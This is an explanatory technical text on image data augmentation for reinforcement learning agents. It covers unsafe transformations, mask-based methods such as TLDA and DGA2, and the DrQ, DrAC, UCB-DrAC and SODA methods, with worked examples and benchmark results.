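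A transformation is unsafe if it can make an image of one situation look like another that calls for a different action, as flipping does with a picture of a pole on a cart.

A slight rotation usually passes this check, because the floor tilts along with the robot and only a tilted camera could produce that image. A shift passes if the image contains a landmark, such as the robot's base. But if the camera shows only a cube on a plain table, a shifted image looks the same as it would if the cube had moved a few centimetres, and the stored movement would miss a cube in that new position.

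Changing the action along with the image can fix some of these errors. If the image is flipped, for example, changing a push to the left into a push to the right makes the record correct again. This is easy for a cart on a straight track, but a robot arm with asymmetrical joints may have no mirrored command.

A crop causes a different problem if it cuts out the cube. An image with the cube just beyond the left edge can then look identical to one with the cube just beyond the right edge, although the two need different actions. Changing the stored action cannot restore the lost information.

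Colour changes are unsafe when colour marks the goal. Suppose a cube lies between two discs, one red and one blue, and the robot has to push it onto the red one. In scene A the red disc is on the left, and in scene B it is on the right. The true values are:

| | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A (red disc on the left) | 10 | 0 |
| Scene B (red disc on the right) | 0 | 10 |

Now suppose that the augmentation exchanges the red and blue channels in half of the training images. If everything else in the picture is grey, scene A with its colours exchanged is identical to scene B. The critic then receives the same picture with two different values for the same action. If the scenes are equally common, the estimate q for a push to the left that minimises the squared error is the average of the two values:

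$$q=\arg\min_{q}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(10-q)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(0-q)^2\right]=5$$

The estimate for a push to the right is also 5, so the critic's estimates favour neither direction, and the cube ends up on the wrong disc about half the time. More training will not help, because the altered images no longer show which disc is the target. If scene A makes up three quarters of the data, the estimates become 7.5 for left and 2.5 for right. The policy then always pushes left, which is correct in 75% of the training attempts but always wrong in scene B.

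Here the mistake lowers the training return, so a comparison with an unaugmented agent would reveal it. The mistake is harder to notice if the training scene contains a single disc that is always red. An agent that has learned to ignore colour will still find the disc, and its training return will look normal, so the failure appears only when someone adds a blue disc to the table.

Other colour changes carry the same risk to different degrees. Grayscale removes the difference between red and blue if the two are equally bright. Random convolution can turn either disc almost any colour, so the agent can still see that the discs differ but may not know which was red. Overlay at a = 0.5 halves the difference between the discs, although the photograph also adds its own colours.

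### Protecting the parts of the image that matter

One way to reduce this risk is to alter only the parts of the image that the agent doesn't need. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, introduced task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA), which uses the policy to find those parts. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. TLDA blurs a small area around the pixel in row i and column j, and calculates

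$$K_{ij}=\frac{\text{change in the policy's action distribution}}{\text{change in the image}}$$

A large K means that the policy is sensitive to that part of the image. TLDA calculates K at every fifth pixel to save time, and sets a mask M to 1 wherever K is at least its average over the image and to 0 elsewhere. The agent then trains on

$$\tilde{o}=M\odot o+(1-M)\odot t(o)$$

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The sensitive areas keep their original pixels, and the rest comes from the strongly augmented image t(o).

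On DMControl-GB, TLDA had the best score in seven of ten combinations of task and visual change. With overlay and a video background, it scored 868 on the walking task, compared with 819 for SVEA. But on a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, TLDA scored 671 and SVEA 782. Yuan and colleagues also tried keeping random patches of the original image. This hindered learning in some tasks, so the benefit depends on which pixels stay unaltered.

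In another test, a simulated arm had to push a red brick to a white mark, and the colours of the arm and the platform changed after training.

| | Training colours | New arm colour | New platform colour | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with random shifts | 141 | 88 | 4 | 5 |
| SVEA | 42 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| TLDA | 109 | 60 | 95 | 56 |

The agent trained with shifts alone did best until the platform changed colour, then failed almost completely. TLDA kept much more of its score, although its scores had a standard deviation of 42 when both colours changed. TLDA also did better than SVEA in a driving simulator, but neither was reliable. Under four kinds of unseen weather, the TLDA agent drove 100 metres in 8% to 18% of attempts and the SVEA agent in 1% to 9%.

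TLDA's mask marks the parts of the image that the policy reacts to, which may not be the parts that matter for the task. If the agent has learned to rely on a shadow, the mask will protect the shadow from alteration and may preserve that reliance. Early in training, the policy may not yet react to the right objects.

Lee and Hwang's diffusion-guided adaptive augmentation (DGA2) also uses a mask, but computes it from the critic. It measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate, and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. It then raises these values to the power 0.3, which increases the small ones, so a pixel with sensitivity 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.5. The new image is a weighted average of the original, which gets these weights, and a scene generated by Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into pictures.

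DGA2 changes the generated scene according to the agent's progress. If the return falls or stays the same from one attempt to the next, the scene stays as it is. If the return rises from $R_{e-1}$ to $R_e$ without reaching the previous best, $R_{max}$, DGA2 calculates a rate of improvement v and mixes new noise z into the noise x behind the current scene:

$$v=12\,\frac{R_e-R_{e-1}}{R_{max}-R_{e-1}},\qquad x_{new}=\frac{x+v\,z}{\sqrt{v^2+1}}$$

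If the agent's return rises from 400 to 450 and its best so far is 600, v is 3. The new noise is then about 0.32 times the old noise plus 0.95 times the fresh noise, so the next scene is very different from the last. When the agent matches or beats its best return, DGA2 starts again from entirely fresh noise.

In the hardest video test on DMControl-GB, SAC averaged 616 with DGA2 and 351 with overlay. Lee and Hwang also added each augmentation to SVEA, which averaged 705 with DGA2 and 510 with overlay. DGA2 differs from plain overlay in its mask, source of pictures and timing, so these scores do not show how much the diffusion model contributed. In a separate test of timing on the walking task, the average over the four test conditions was 567 with DGA2's rule, 533 with a new scene for every attempt, and 487 with a single scene throughout.

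DGA2's extra complexity does not always improve results. When the colours changed strongly, SAC scored slightly higher with random convolution (852) than with DGA2 (834). Lee and Hwang also added DGA2 to PIE-G, which uses a pretrained encoder, and tested it with a simulated robot hand. With a full video background, success at opening a door rose from 41% to 53%, but success at using a hammer fell from 46% to 22%. Each result is an average of only three runs.

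### A selection procedure

The choice can follow four steps:

1. Name the expected change and its size, using the test plan. For the cube-pushing robot, this might be a warmer lamp and a camera that may tilt by up to five degrees.
2. List the transformations that resemble the change. The lamp suggests colour jitter or random convolution, and the camera suggests small shifts and rotations.
3. Strike out those that can change the right action or hide something the agent needs. If the robot has to tell a red disc from a blue one, random convolution and large changes of hue should go, but small changes of brightness and warmth can stay.
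4. Test several strengths of whatever remains.

The table below can help with the second and third steps.

| Transformation | Change it resembles | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Shift or crop | Small camera displacement | An object leaves the frame, or there is no landmark to show that the picture has moved |
| Rotation | Camera roll | The tilted picture matches another real situation |
| Flip | A mirrored scene | Left and right need different actions, and the stored action stays the same |
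| Colour jitter or random convolution | New lighting, paint or textures | Colour marks the goal or a danger |
| Overlay | New background | The photograph hides a small or faint object |
| Cutout | An obstruction in front of the camera | The rectangle covers the cube or the target |

A quick check at the third step is to look at a few dozen altered images. If a person who knows the task cannot tell from the altered image what the robot should do, the agent probably can't either. This check is still needed with automatic selection methods such as UCB-DrAC, which chooses between transformations during training but only from a list that someone has to supply.

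For the fourth step, the researcher can use an agent trained without augmentation to make a first estimate of hardness before any new training. The researcher then trains agents at three or four strengths, such as overlay with a = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and tests each agent in the training scene and in the changed conditions set aside for tuning. The best strength scores highest in those changed conditions while keeping the return in the training scene above the minimum in the test plan. If two strengths score about the same, the weaker one is safer because it hides less of the image.

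## Keeping learning stable: DrQ and DrAC

After choosing a transformation, a researcher must decide where in the learning algorithm to apply it. RAD takes the simplest option, altering every image in a training batch and leaving the algorithm unchanged. This can damage learning in two ways. In methods that learn from a replay buffer, such as SAC, random changes to the next observation make the critic's learning target noisy. In PPO, which compares an action's probability before and after an update, an altered image distorts the comparison. Two methods from 2020 address these problems. DrQ (data-regularized Q) deals with the noisy targets, and DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic) deals with the distorted comparison.

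### DrQ: averaging over shifted copies

Kostrikov and colleagues reduce the noise in the learning target by averaging. For each record (o, a, r, o′) from the replay buffer, DrQ does the following:

1. It makes K randomly shifted copies of the next observation o′. For each copy, the actor proposes an action and the slow copy of the critic estimates its value.
2. It averages the K estimates to form one target, y.
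3. It makes M shifted copies of the current observation o, with shifts drawn independently of the first set, and trains the critic to predict y from each of them.

In symbols, with $t_k$ and $t_m$ for the random shifts:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_{\psi}\big(t_k(o'),a'_k\big),\qquad L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(Q_{\theta}\big(t_m(o),a\big)-y\Big)^2$$

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimate for a shifted copy is either 46 or 54, with equal probability. With one copy, the target is either 46.54 or 54.46, with a variance of 15.7. Averaging over two independent copies gives a target of 50.5 half the time and each extreme value a quarter of the time, so the variance falls to 7.8. Four copies reduce it to 3.9. In general, averaging K independent estimates divides the variance by K.

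Averaging cannot remove an error that all the copies share. If the transformation lowers every estimate by 10, the average is also 10 too low.

Training on the M copies of the current observation teaches the critic to give the same value to shifted versions of an image. The actor also trains on shifted images, but the agent acts on unaltered ones. With K = M = 1, DrQ is the same as RAD with random shifts, apart from some settings. Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2 for their control tasks. Increasing K and M generally helped, especially on harder tasks, but each extra copy adds computation.

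DrQ was tested on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs for each. The table gives the simple average of the six published task scores. CURL trains its encoder to recognise when two crops come from the same image. The last agent in the table receives the true positions and speeds instead of images.

| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 688 | 882 |
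| CURL | 552 | 834 |
| SAC with the true state | 699 | 915 |

DrQ performed almost as well as an agent that did not have to interpret images. Its advantage over CURL was largest early in training, when data are scarcest. The CURL scores come from CURL's developers, so differences in code may account for part of the gap.

Kostrikov and colleagues also added image augmentation to a version of DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, and trained it for 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the median score across games rose from 0.058 to 0.268. CURL scored 0.248, but with five runs or fewer per game, the difference means little. This experiment used K = M = 1, so the improvement came from altering the images, not from averaging.

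These scores are now mainly of historical interest. DrQ-v2, the 2021 successor, dropped the averaged target, and CycAug later outperformed DrQ-v2 on control tasks. The scene stayed the same in the DrQ experiments, so they show faster learning but not robustness to a changed scene.

### How augmentation distorts PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an on-policy method, so it learns from actions its policy has just taken and then discards them. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) used PPO on Procgen. The agent played 64 copies of a game for 256 steps each, then trained on the resulting 16,384 records three times, in eight batches per pass, before collecting new ones.

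For each record, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. A positive advantage is a reason to make the action more likely, and a negative one is a reason to make it less likely. However, the policy changes after every batch, while the records still come from the version that acted. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one:

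$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Once an action's probability has moved far enough in the right direction, the clipped term stops PPO from pushing it further on the same data.

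Before the first update, the new and old policies are identical, so ρ should be 1 for every record. But ρ can differ from 1 if the new policy receives an augmented image. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the clean image and 0.1 on the augmented one. Then ρ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, although the policy has not changed.

If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 0.2 and the clipped term is 0.8, so PPO uses the smaller, 0.2. Training still makes the good action more likely, but it gives the record only a fifth of its proper weight.

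If the advantage is −1, the two terms are −0.2 and −0.8, and PPO uses the smaller, −0.8. This value is constant, so its gradient is zero and the record has no effect. PPO treats the bad action as if training had already made it rare, but the agent still takes it half the time on clean images.

The reverse case can do more harm. If the probability is 0.1 on the clean image and 0.5 on the augmented one, the ratio is 5. With an advantage of +1, PPO uses the clipped value of 1.2 and learns nothing from the record. With an advantage of −1, it uses −5, so the record has five times its proper weight. Clipping does not limit this weight, and Raileanu and colleagues point out that some transformations can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

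Calculating both probabilities on the augmented image would bring the ratio back to 1 before the first update. Raileanu and colleagues also reject this, because the agent chose its action from the clean image. In the first example, the action appears in the records half the time, but the policy would have chosen it only 10% of the time on the augmented image, and a ratio of 1 does not correct for that mismatch.

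When Raileanu and colleagues applied grayscale or random convolution directly to PPO's inputs in the Procgen games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, the agents did much worse on the test levels than PPO without augmentation. DrAC, with the same transformations, did about as well as plain PPO or better.

### DrAC: augmentation as a penalty

DrAC leaves PPO's own objective on clean images, so the ratio keeps its proper meaning. The augmented images appear only in two penalties, which Raileanu and colleagues subtract from that objective:

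$$J_{\text{DrAC}}=J_{\text{PPO}}-\alpha\,(G_{\pi}+G_{V})$$

$$G_{\pi}=\text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid t(o))\big],\qquad G_{V}=\big(V(o)-V(t(o))\big)^2$$

The first penalty applies to the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on the clean image, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the augmented one, then

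$$G_{\pi}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.51$$

If training moves the second pair to 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.02.

The second penalty applies to PPO's critic, which estimates V(o), the expected return from an observation without specifying an action. If V is 10 on the clean image and 7 on the augmented one, the penalty is (10 − 7)² = 9. Raileanu and colleagues tried several values of the weight α and chose 0.1.

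Both DrAC penalties treat the outputs for the clean image as fixed and adjust those for the augmented image to match. The penalties therefore do not directly pull the clean outputs towards poor outputs for augmented images, although they could still affect the clean outputs indirectly because the networks share weights.

Raileanu and colleagues trained each agent ten times on every Procgen game, using the easy version with 200 training levels. The table gives scores as a percentage of PPO's score on the same game, averaged over the games.

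| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without augmentation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD, best transformation for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best transformation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC with the policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| DrAC with the value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC with crops in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC with a random choice at each update | 99.5 | 103.4 |
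| UCB-DrAC, automatic choice | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Removing the policy penalty lowered DrAC's test score from 138.1 to 115.4, and removing the value penalty lowered it to 126.6. With only one penalty, DrAC did worse on the test levels than RAD, which augments the inputs of both networks. Correcting PPO's ratio is therefore not enough, and both networks also need to learn from the augmented images.

DrAC's lead over RAD on the test levels is only 6.8 points, with standard deviations of about 10 for both methods. If those standard deviations describe the spread between the ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5, so the lead could be due to chance. The distorted ratio severely harmed results with grayscale and random convolution in three games, but it seems to matter much less when each game uses the transformation that suits it best.

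The choice of the best transformation for each game also used scores from the test levels, which inflates the results of both RAD and DrAC. UCB-DrAC does not have this advantage, because it chooses transformations based on returns during training.

A few games account for much of UCB-DrAC's average gain of 40%, and the median gain across games was 18.5%. In BigFish, the test score rose from 4.0 to 9.7, but in CoinRun it stayed at 8.5. The published table gives PPO a test score of 11.7 in Dodgeball, which is probably a misprint for 1.7, since only 1.7 fits the reported average. Without BigFish and Dodgeball, the average gain over the remaining 14 games is about 20%.

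A generalisation gap also remains. In BigFish, UCB-DrAC scored 13.2 on the training levels and 9.7 on the test levels.

Raileanu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance separately. They replaced the background in images from training levels with one from another game and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. Augmentation made the policies less sensitive to the background, but they still reacted to it.

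### UCB-DrAC: choosing the transformation during training

No single transformation was best in every Procgen game, and the best choice was hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but colour jitter did best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. UCB-DrAC tries eight transformations during training and gradually favours those followed by high returns.

It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Before update number n, it chooses the transformation f with the highest value of

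$$R(f)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N(f)}}$$

R(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, and N(f) is the number of times the agent has used f. The second term, the upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus, favours transformations that the agent has seldom tried. UCB-DrAC uses only recent returns because the agent improves as it trains, which makes old returns a poor guide.

Suppose that, at update 100, the agent has used crops 60 times with a recent average return of 5.00, and colour jitter five times with an average of 4.95. With c = 0.1, the bonus is 0.03 for crops and 0.10 for jitter. The totals are 5.03 and 5.05, so the agent tries jitter again. The bonus for jitter shrinks each time it is used, so if its returns stay lower, the agent goes back to crops.

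UCB-DrAC takes longer to settle on a transformation when the options have similar effects. In Dodgeball, it settled on crops early. In Ninja, where the transformations had similar effects at first, it needed 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter. The agent may commit to a poor choice if the exploration coefficient c is too small, or keep experimenting for too long if it is too large.

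UCB-DrAC scored about the same as DrAC with the best fixed transformation, and it needed one training run, whereas trying eight transformations separately would take eight. However, DrAC with crops in every game scored only seven points lower on the test levels, so UCB-DrAC adds little where one transformation already works well across tasks.

UCB-DrAC selects transformations that give high returns in training, but these may not be the ones that prepare the agent for a changed scene. On Procgen, training returns partly reflect generalisation, since the 200 training levels already vary in layout and appearance. When a robot trains in one fixed scene, its returns don't show which transformation would help in a different one. UCB-DrAC might then choose small shifts because they speed up learning, even if the expected change is a new wall colour.

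Raileanu and colleagues later reported that combining UCB-DrAC with prioritized level replay, which picks the training levels the agent can still learn most from, raised its gain over PPO to 76%.

*Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) still used PPO and DrAC as baselines on Procgen. Its method, ADEPT, uses a bandit to choose how many times the agent goes through each set of records. PPO and DrAC normally make three passes. When the bandit used the UCB rule, DrAC needed about 69% of its usual computation to match or exceed its usual training score in several games.

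### What the variance measurements show

*Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) puts RAD, DrQ and DrAC into one mathematical framework. RAD and DrQ replace clean images with augmented ones, whereas DrAC adds a penalty for inconsistent outputs. For the critic, the two approaches are closely related. A penalty that compares the estimate for the augmented image with the clean learning target has the same effect as training on a mixture of clean and augmented images, in equal parts when the penalty weight is 1.

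In SAC, the actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, so training on augmented images makes the policy consistent only if the critic already assigns the same values to an image and its altered copies. Early in training it usually does not, which is an argument for adding a KL penalty directly to the policy.

Hu and colleagues measured each component's effect on a task where a two-legged figure has to run, with random shifts as the augmentation. They trained each agent five times. The first two result columns show standard deviations across shifted copies, and the last shows the average KL divergence between the policy's outputs for two shifted copies.

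| Method | M, K | Critic loss | Learning target | Policy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 1, 1 | 0.772 | 0.321 | 0.266 |
| RAD with a second copy of o | 2, 1 | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| DrQ | 2, 2 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| DrQ with a KL penalty | 2, 2 | 0.319 | 0.183 | 0.099 |
| DrQ with KL and tangent prop | 2, 2 | 0.280 | 0.182 | 0.101 |

Most of the reduction came from the second copy of the current observation. This copy also made the target less variable, even though the target still used only one copy of the next observation. This was presumably because the critic had learned to give more consistent estimates. Adding a second copy of the next observation, which gives DrQ's averaged target, then made little difference (0.234 to 0.225, within the spread between runs). The KL penalty further reduced the variation in the target and cut the policy difference by about two thirds.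 These results come from one task with a weak augmentation, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks or augmentations.

Tangent prop, the last addition, is a penalty from computer vision that Hu and colleagues adapted to the critic. If τ is the size of the transformation, such as the number of pixels in a shift, the penalty pushes the critic's slope with respect to τ towards zero:

$$\frac{\partial Q(t_\tau(o),a)}{\partial\tau}\approx\frac{Q(t_{\tau+\delta}(o),a)-Q(t_\tau(o),a)}{\delta}\approx 0$$

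If the estimate falls from 50 to 48 when a shift grows from two pixels to three, the slope is −2 per pixel, and training pushes it toward zero.

Hu and colleagues then tested the full method with random overlay on DMControl-GB, in the video_hard condition. They compared it with SVEA, which keeps strong augmentation out of the learning target. Their method averaged 547 over five tasks, and SVEA averaged 475. Their method scored higher on every task, but the difference was more than twice its standard error only on finger-spin. They had also tuned the tangent-prop weight while leaving SVEA at its published settings.

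### Noise or bias in the target

Random convolution gave different results from random shifts. Hansen and colleagues had attributed the instability under strong augmentation mainly to variance in the target. Hu and colleagues trained one agent with random convolution in the target and one without, then compared each agent's targets with the returns it later collected.

| After 500,000 steps | With convolution in the target | Without |
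|---|---|---|
| Mean target | 185.9 | 239.4 |
| Variance of the target | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error of the target | 55.4 | 28.8 |

The variance rose but remained tiny compared with the mean target of 186. The squared error, which Hu and colleagues call the bias, nearly doubled to 55.4, but that is a typical error of only about 7 points, far less than the difference of 53 between the two mean targets. The lower targets must therefore largely reflect the policy actually earning less.

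Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the transformation. A four-pixel shift has only 81 versions, whereas random convolution has infinitely many, so the critic needs more training before it gives consistent values. Averaging more copies would do little to reduce this error, but making four updates per training step instead of one helped.

They suggest a test for whether a transformation is hard to learn in this sense. After 100,000 steps, the researcher alters the same image twice and measures the cosine similarity of the encoder's two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On the walking task, the similarity for the actor's encoder was 0.91 with overlay, about the same as with random shifts. It was 0.85 with convolution and 0.54 with rotation.

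Strong augmentation in the target is not always harmful. Overlay did not hurt performance on that task, but convolution and rotation slowed learning unless the agent made extra updates.

Their results lead to practical advice for agents that learn from a replay buffer:

- Use at least two altered copies of each observation, if the extra computation is affordable.
- Add a KL penalty to the policy, and treat the output that serves as the reference as fixed. Hu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1.
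- Add tangent prop if the critic's estimates still change with the size of the transformation.
- Measure the feature similarity early in training. If it is well below the value for random shifts, keep the transformation out of the learning target or make more updates per step.

The advice assumes that the transformation doesn't change the right action. If it does, these penalties will train the networks more firmly towards the wrong answer.

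## Soft data augmentation: training the encoder apart from the policy

DrQ and DrAC both use altered images to train the actor and the critic, though DrAC does so only through penalties. In soft data augmentation (SODA), Hansen and Wang train the actor and critic on clean images with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and use strongly altered images only in a second task that trains the shared encoder. In this task, the network predicts the features of the clean image from the altered one. The constraint is "soft" because it pulls the two sets of features together without forcing them to match.

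### The training procedure

SODA starts from an agent with a shared encoder, f. In Hansen and Wang's control tasks, f has 11 convolutional layers and turns a stack of three frames into 14,112 numbers. SODA adds three parts, which the agent needs only during training:

- a projection, g, which compresses the encoder's output into K = 100 numbers
- a predictor, h, which maps one vector of 100 numbers to another
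- a target copy of the encoder and the projection, with its own weights, ψ

Suppose o shows a walking figure, and t(o) is the same image with a photograph of a forest blended in. The main network processes the altered image, and the target copy processes the clean one:

$$\hat z=h_\theta\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(t(o)))\big),\qquad z^*=g_\psi(f_\psi(o))$$

Training changes the main weights, θ, to bring ẑ closer to z\*. It does not adjust ψ directly. After each SODA update, the target copy moves a small step towards the main network:

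$$\psi\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\psi+\tau\,\theta,\qquad \tau=0.005$$

If the main network stopped changing, the target copy would take about 138 updates to close half the distance to it. The main network therefore has a fairly steady target to predict.

The algorithm repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Draw 128 records from the replay buffer and make an ordinary SAC update on the clean images. This changes the encoder as well as the actor and critic.
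2. Do the same with a second batch.
3. Draw 256 observations and alter each one with a randomly chosen version of the transformation.
4. Calculate ẑ from each altered image and z\* from the clean original.
5. Adjust the encoder, projection and predictor to reduce the difference between ẑ and z\*.
6. Move the target copy 0.5% of the way towards the main network.

Hansen and Wang found that one SODA update for every two reinforcement learning updates was enough. The SODA updates use a lower learning rate (0.0003 instead of 0.001). After training, a user can discard the projection, the predictor and the target copy. The agent then runs only the encoder and the policy, so SODA adds no delay when a robot chooses an action.

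Hansen and Wang still applied RAD's random crop to the clean images. They used the same crop for every method they compared, so their experiments test the effect of adding strong augmentation to a weak one.

### The consistency loss

SODA scales both vectors to length 1 before comparing them:

$$L_{\text{SODA}}=\left\|\frac{\hat z}{\|\hat z\|}-\frac{z^*}{\|z^*\|}\right\|^2$$

For example, let ẑ = (3, 4) and z\* = (1, 0). The first vector has length 5, so scaling turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The second already has length 1. The loss is

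$$(0.6-1)^2+(0.8-0)^2=0.16+0.64=0.8$$

The loss depends only on the angle between the vectors, and equals 2 minus twice its cosine. Here the cosine is 0.6, so the loss is again 0.8. The loss ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 4 for opposite vectors. Scaling a vector, for example from (3, 4) to (6, 8), does not change the loss, so the network cannot reduce it by making all its outputs smaller.

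This design comes from BYOL, a 2020 method for learning image features without labels. BYOL matches two altered copies of an image, whereas SODA matches an altered copy to the original. Neither method needs negative examples, the unrelated images that CURL uses for contrast.

The policy can receive different inputs from the two images even when the loss is low. SODA compares the 100 numbers produced by the projection and predictor, but the actor and critic use the encoder's full output. Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers and the projection keeps the first. If the clean image gives (5, 1) and the altered image gives (5, 9), the loss can be zero although the policy's inputs differ. The actor and critic never train on features from strongly altered images, so they are not trained to handle any difference that remains.

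### The mutual-information argument

Hansen and Wang justify the loss with an argument about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If z′ = g(f(t(o))) is the projection of the altered image, the quantity they want to maximise is

$$I(z^*;z')=\sum_{z',\,z^*}p(z^*,z')\,\log\frac{p(z^*\mid z')}{p(z^*)}$$

This can never exceed the mutual information between the two images, because calculating features from an image cannot add information to it.

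The sum is impractical to optimise directly, so Hansen and Wang replace it with the consistency loss. They assume that the target encoder and projection preserve as much of the information in the clean image as possible. If the main network can then predict z\* from the altered image, its features must also hold that information and ignore what the augmentation added. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice, but they found the loss to be a good enough approximation.

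Without that assumption, a low loss says little about mutual information. Take a task with four equally likely states, and suppose the features of the clean and altered images always match exactly:

| What the encoder does | Mutual information | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each state its own vector | 2 bits | 0 |
| Gives one vector to two states and another to the other two | 1 bit | 0 |
| Gives every state the same vector | 0 bits | 0 |

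All three encoders have a perfect loss, but the last is useless for control. The loss is therefore a heuristic. Minimising it makes the features agree, but something else has to make them informative.

The argument also doesn't show that the encoder discards the right features. Random overlay makes the background unreliable, which discourages features that depend on it. But a shadow that moves with the agent's body appears in both images, at half strength in the altered one when a = 0.5. An encoder that tracks the shadow can still match the two images, so the loss does little to make it discard the shadow.

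### Why the features do not collapse

The consistency loss does not rule out collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same features, but Hansen and Wang give two reasons why this should not happen.

The soft data augmentation paper gives two reasons to expect that the encoder will not collapse to producing the same features for every input. First, the work on BYOL found that collapsed solutions are unstable when the target copy of the encoder keeps changing. Second, reinforcement learning trains the same encoder. If its features were constant, the critic could not tell good situations from bad ones, and the critic's loss would push the encoder back towards useful features.

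The second reason applies to the encoder but not to the projection g, because the reinforcement learning loss does not train g. If the projection alone collapsed, the agent could still learn its task, but the SODA loss would be zero and the encoder would learn nothing from it about altered images. A SODA loss that falls almost to zero early in training is therefore worth checking, by measuring how much the projected vectors vary between different clean images.

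The predictor is not strictly necessary. Hansen and Wang kept it because agents learned faster with it, perhaps because the target keeps changing.

### Results on simulated control tasks

Hansen and Wang tested SODA on five tasks from DMControl-GB, a benchmark where agents train in a single scene and are then tested with different colours and backgrounds. They trained each agent five times. Their main comparison tested each task with random colours (color_hard) and with video in place of the sky (video_easy), for a total of ten tests. SODA with overlay beat CURL, RAD and PAD in nine of them. PAD had an advantage because it keeps adjusting its encoder to the new images after deployment.

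The gain varied greatly. With video backgrounds, SODA scored 875 on the ball-in-cup task, compared with 481 for the next best of these methods. On finger-spin, it scored 695 and PAD scored 691, with standard deviations of 97 and 80, so the two effectively tied.

CURL, RAD and PAD did not use overlay, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of the augmentation from that of SODA. Hansen and Wang also trained SAC directly on the strongly altered images, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives video_easy scores, averaged here over the five tasks.

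| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| SAC with crops only (RAD) | 521 |
| SAC trained on random convolution | 277 |
| SODA with random convolution | 583 |
| SAC trained on overlay | 743 |
| SODA with overlay | 810 |

Overlay improved the average by 222 points when SAC trained on it directly, and SODA added another 67, so most of the gain came from the choice of augmentation. SODA made a much bigger difference with random convolution. Training SAC directly on convolved images almost halved its score, while SODA with the same transformation scored slightly higher than the agent with crops alone. Keeping altered images out of policy learning is most useful when they would otherwise disrupt it.

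SODA adds a training task to SAC and keeps the policy's images unaltered. To separate the effects of these two choices, Hansen and Wang ran an ablation on the two walker tasks, applying random convolution to the images in reinforcement learning only, in both reinforcement learning and the SODA task, or in the SODA task only. The first agent learned worst. Adding the SODA task while still altering the policy's images helped considerably, and leaving those images unaltered helped further. The ablation measured return in the training scene, so it is evidence about stable learning and not about robustness.

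SODA did much worse on the hardest test, video_hard, where video replaces the floor as well as the sky. On the walking task, it scored 768 in video_easy but only 381 in video_hard, still far above PAD's 93. Its average over all five tasks fell from 810 to 442. One possible reason is that overlay never removes the real floor. At a = 0.5, the original image keeps half its weight in every training example, so an encoder can still use the floor as a reference.

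### Pushing a cube with a simulated arm

Hansen and Wang also used SODA in the cube-pushing task, whose tests vary the camera, lighting and textures as well as the colours or background. An average return of 25 means the cube spent more than half of the 50 steps on the disc.

| Agent | Training scene | Random colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with crops only | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
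| SAC trained on random convolution | 0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| SODA with random convolution | 14.4 | 1.4 | −4.5 |
| SAC trained on overlay | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| SODA with overlay | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

With random convolution, SODA let the agent learn the task but did not make it robust to visual changes. It raised the return in the training scene from 0.2 to 14.4, the same level as plain SAC. With random colours, however, it scored only 1.4, compared with 7.2 for plain SAC. This gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With video backgrounds, SODA scored −4.5, so the penalty for distance outweighed any reward for reaching the disc.

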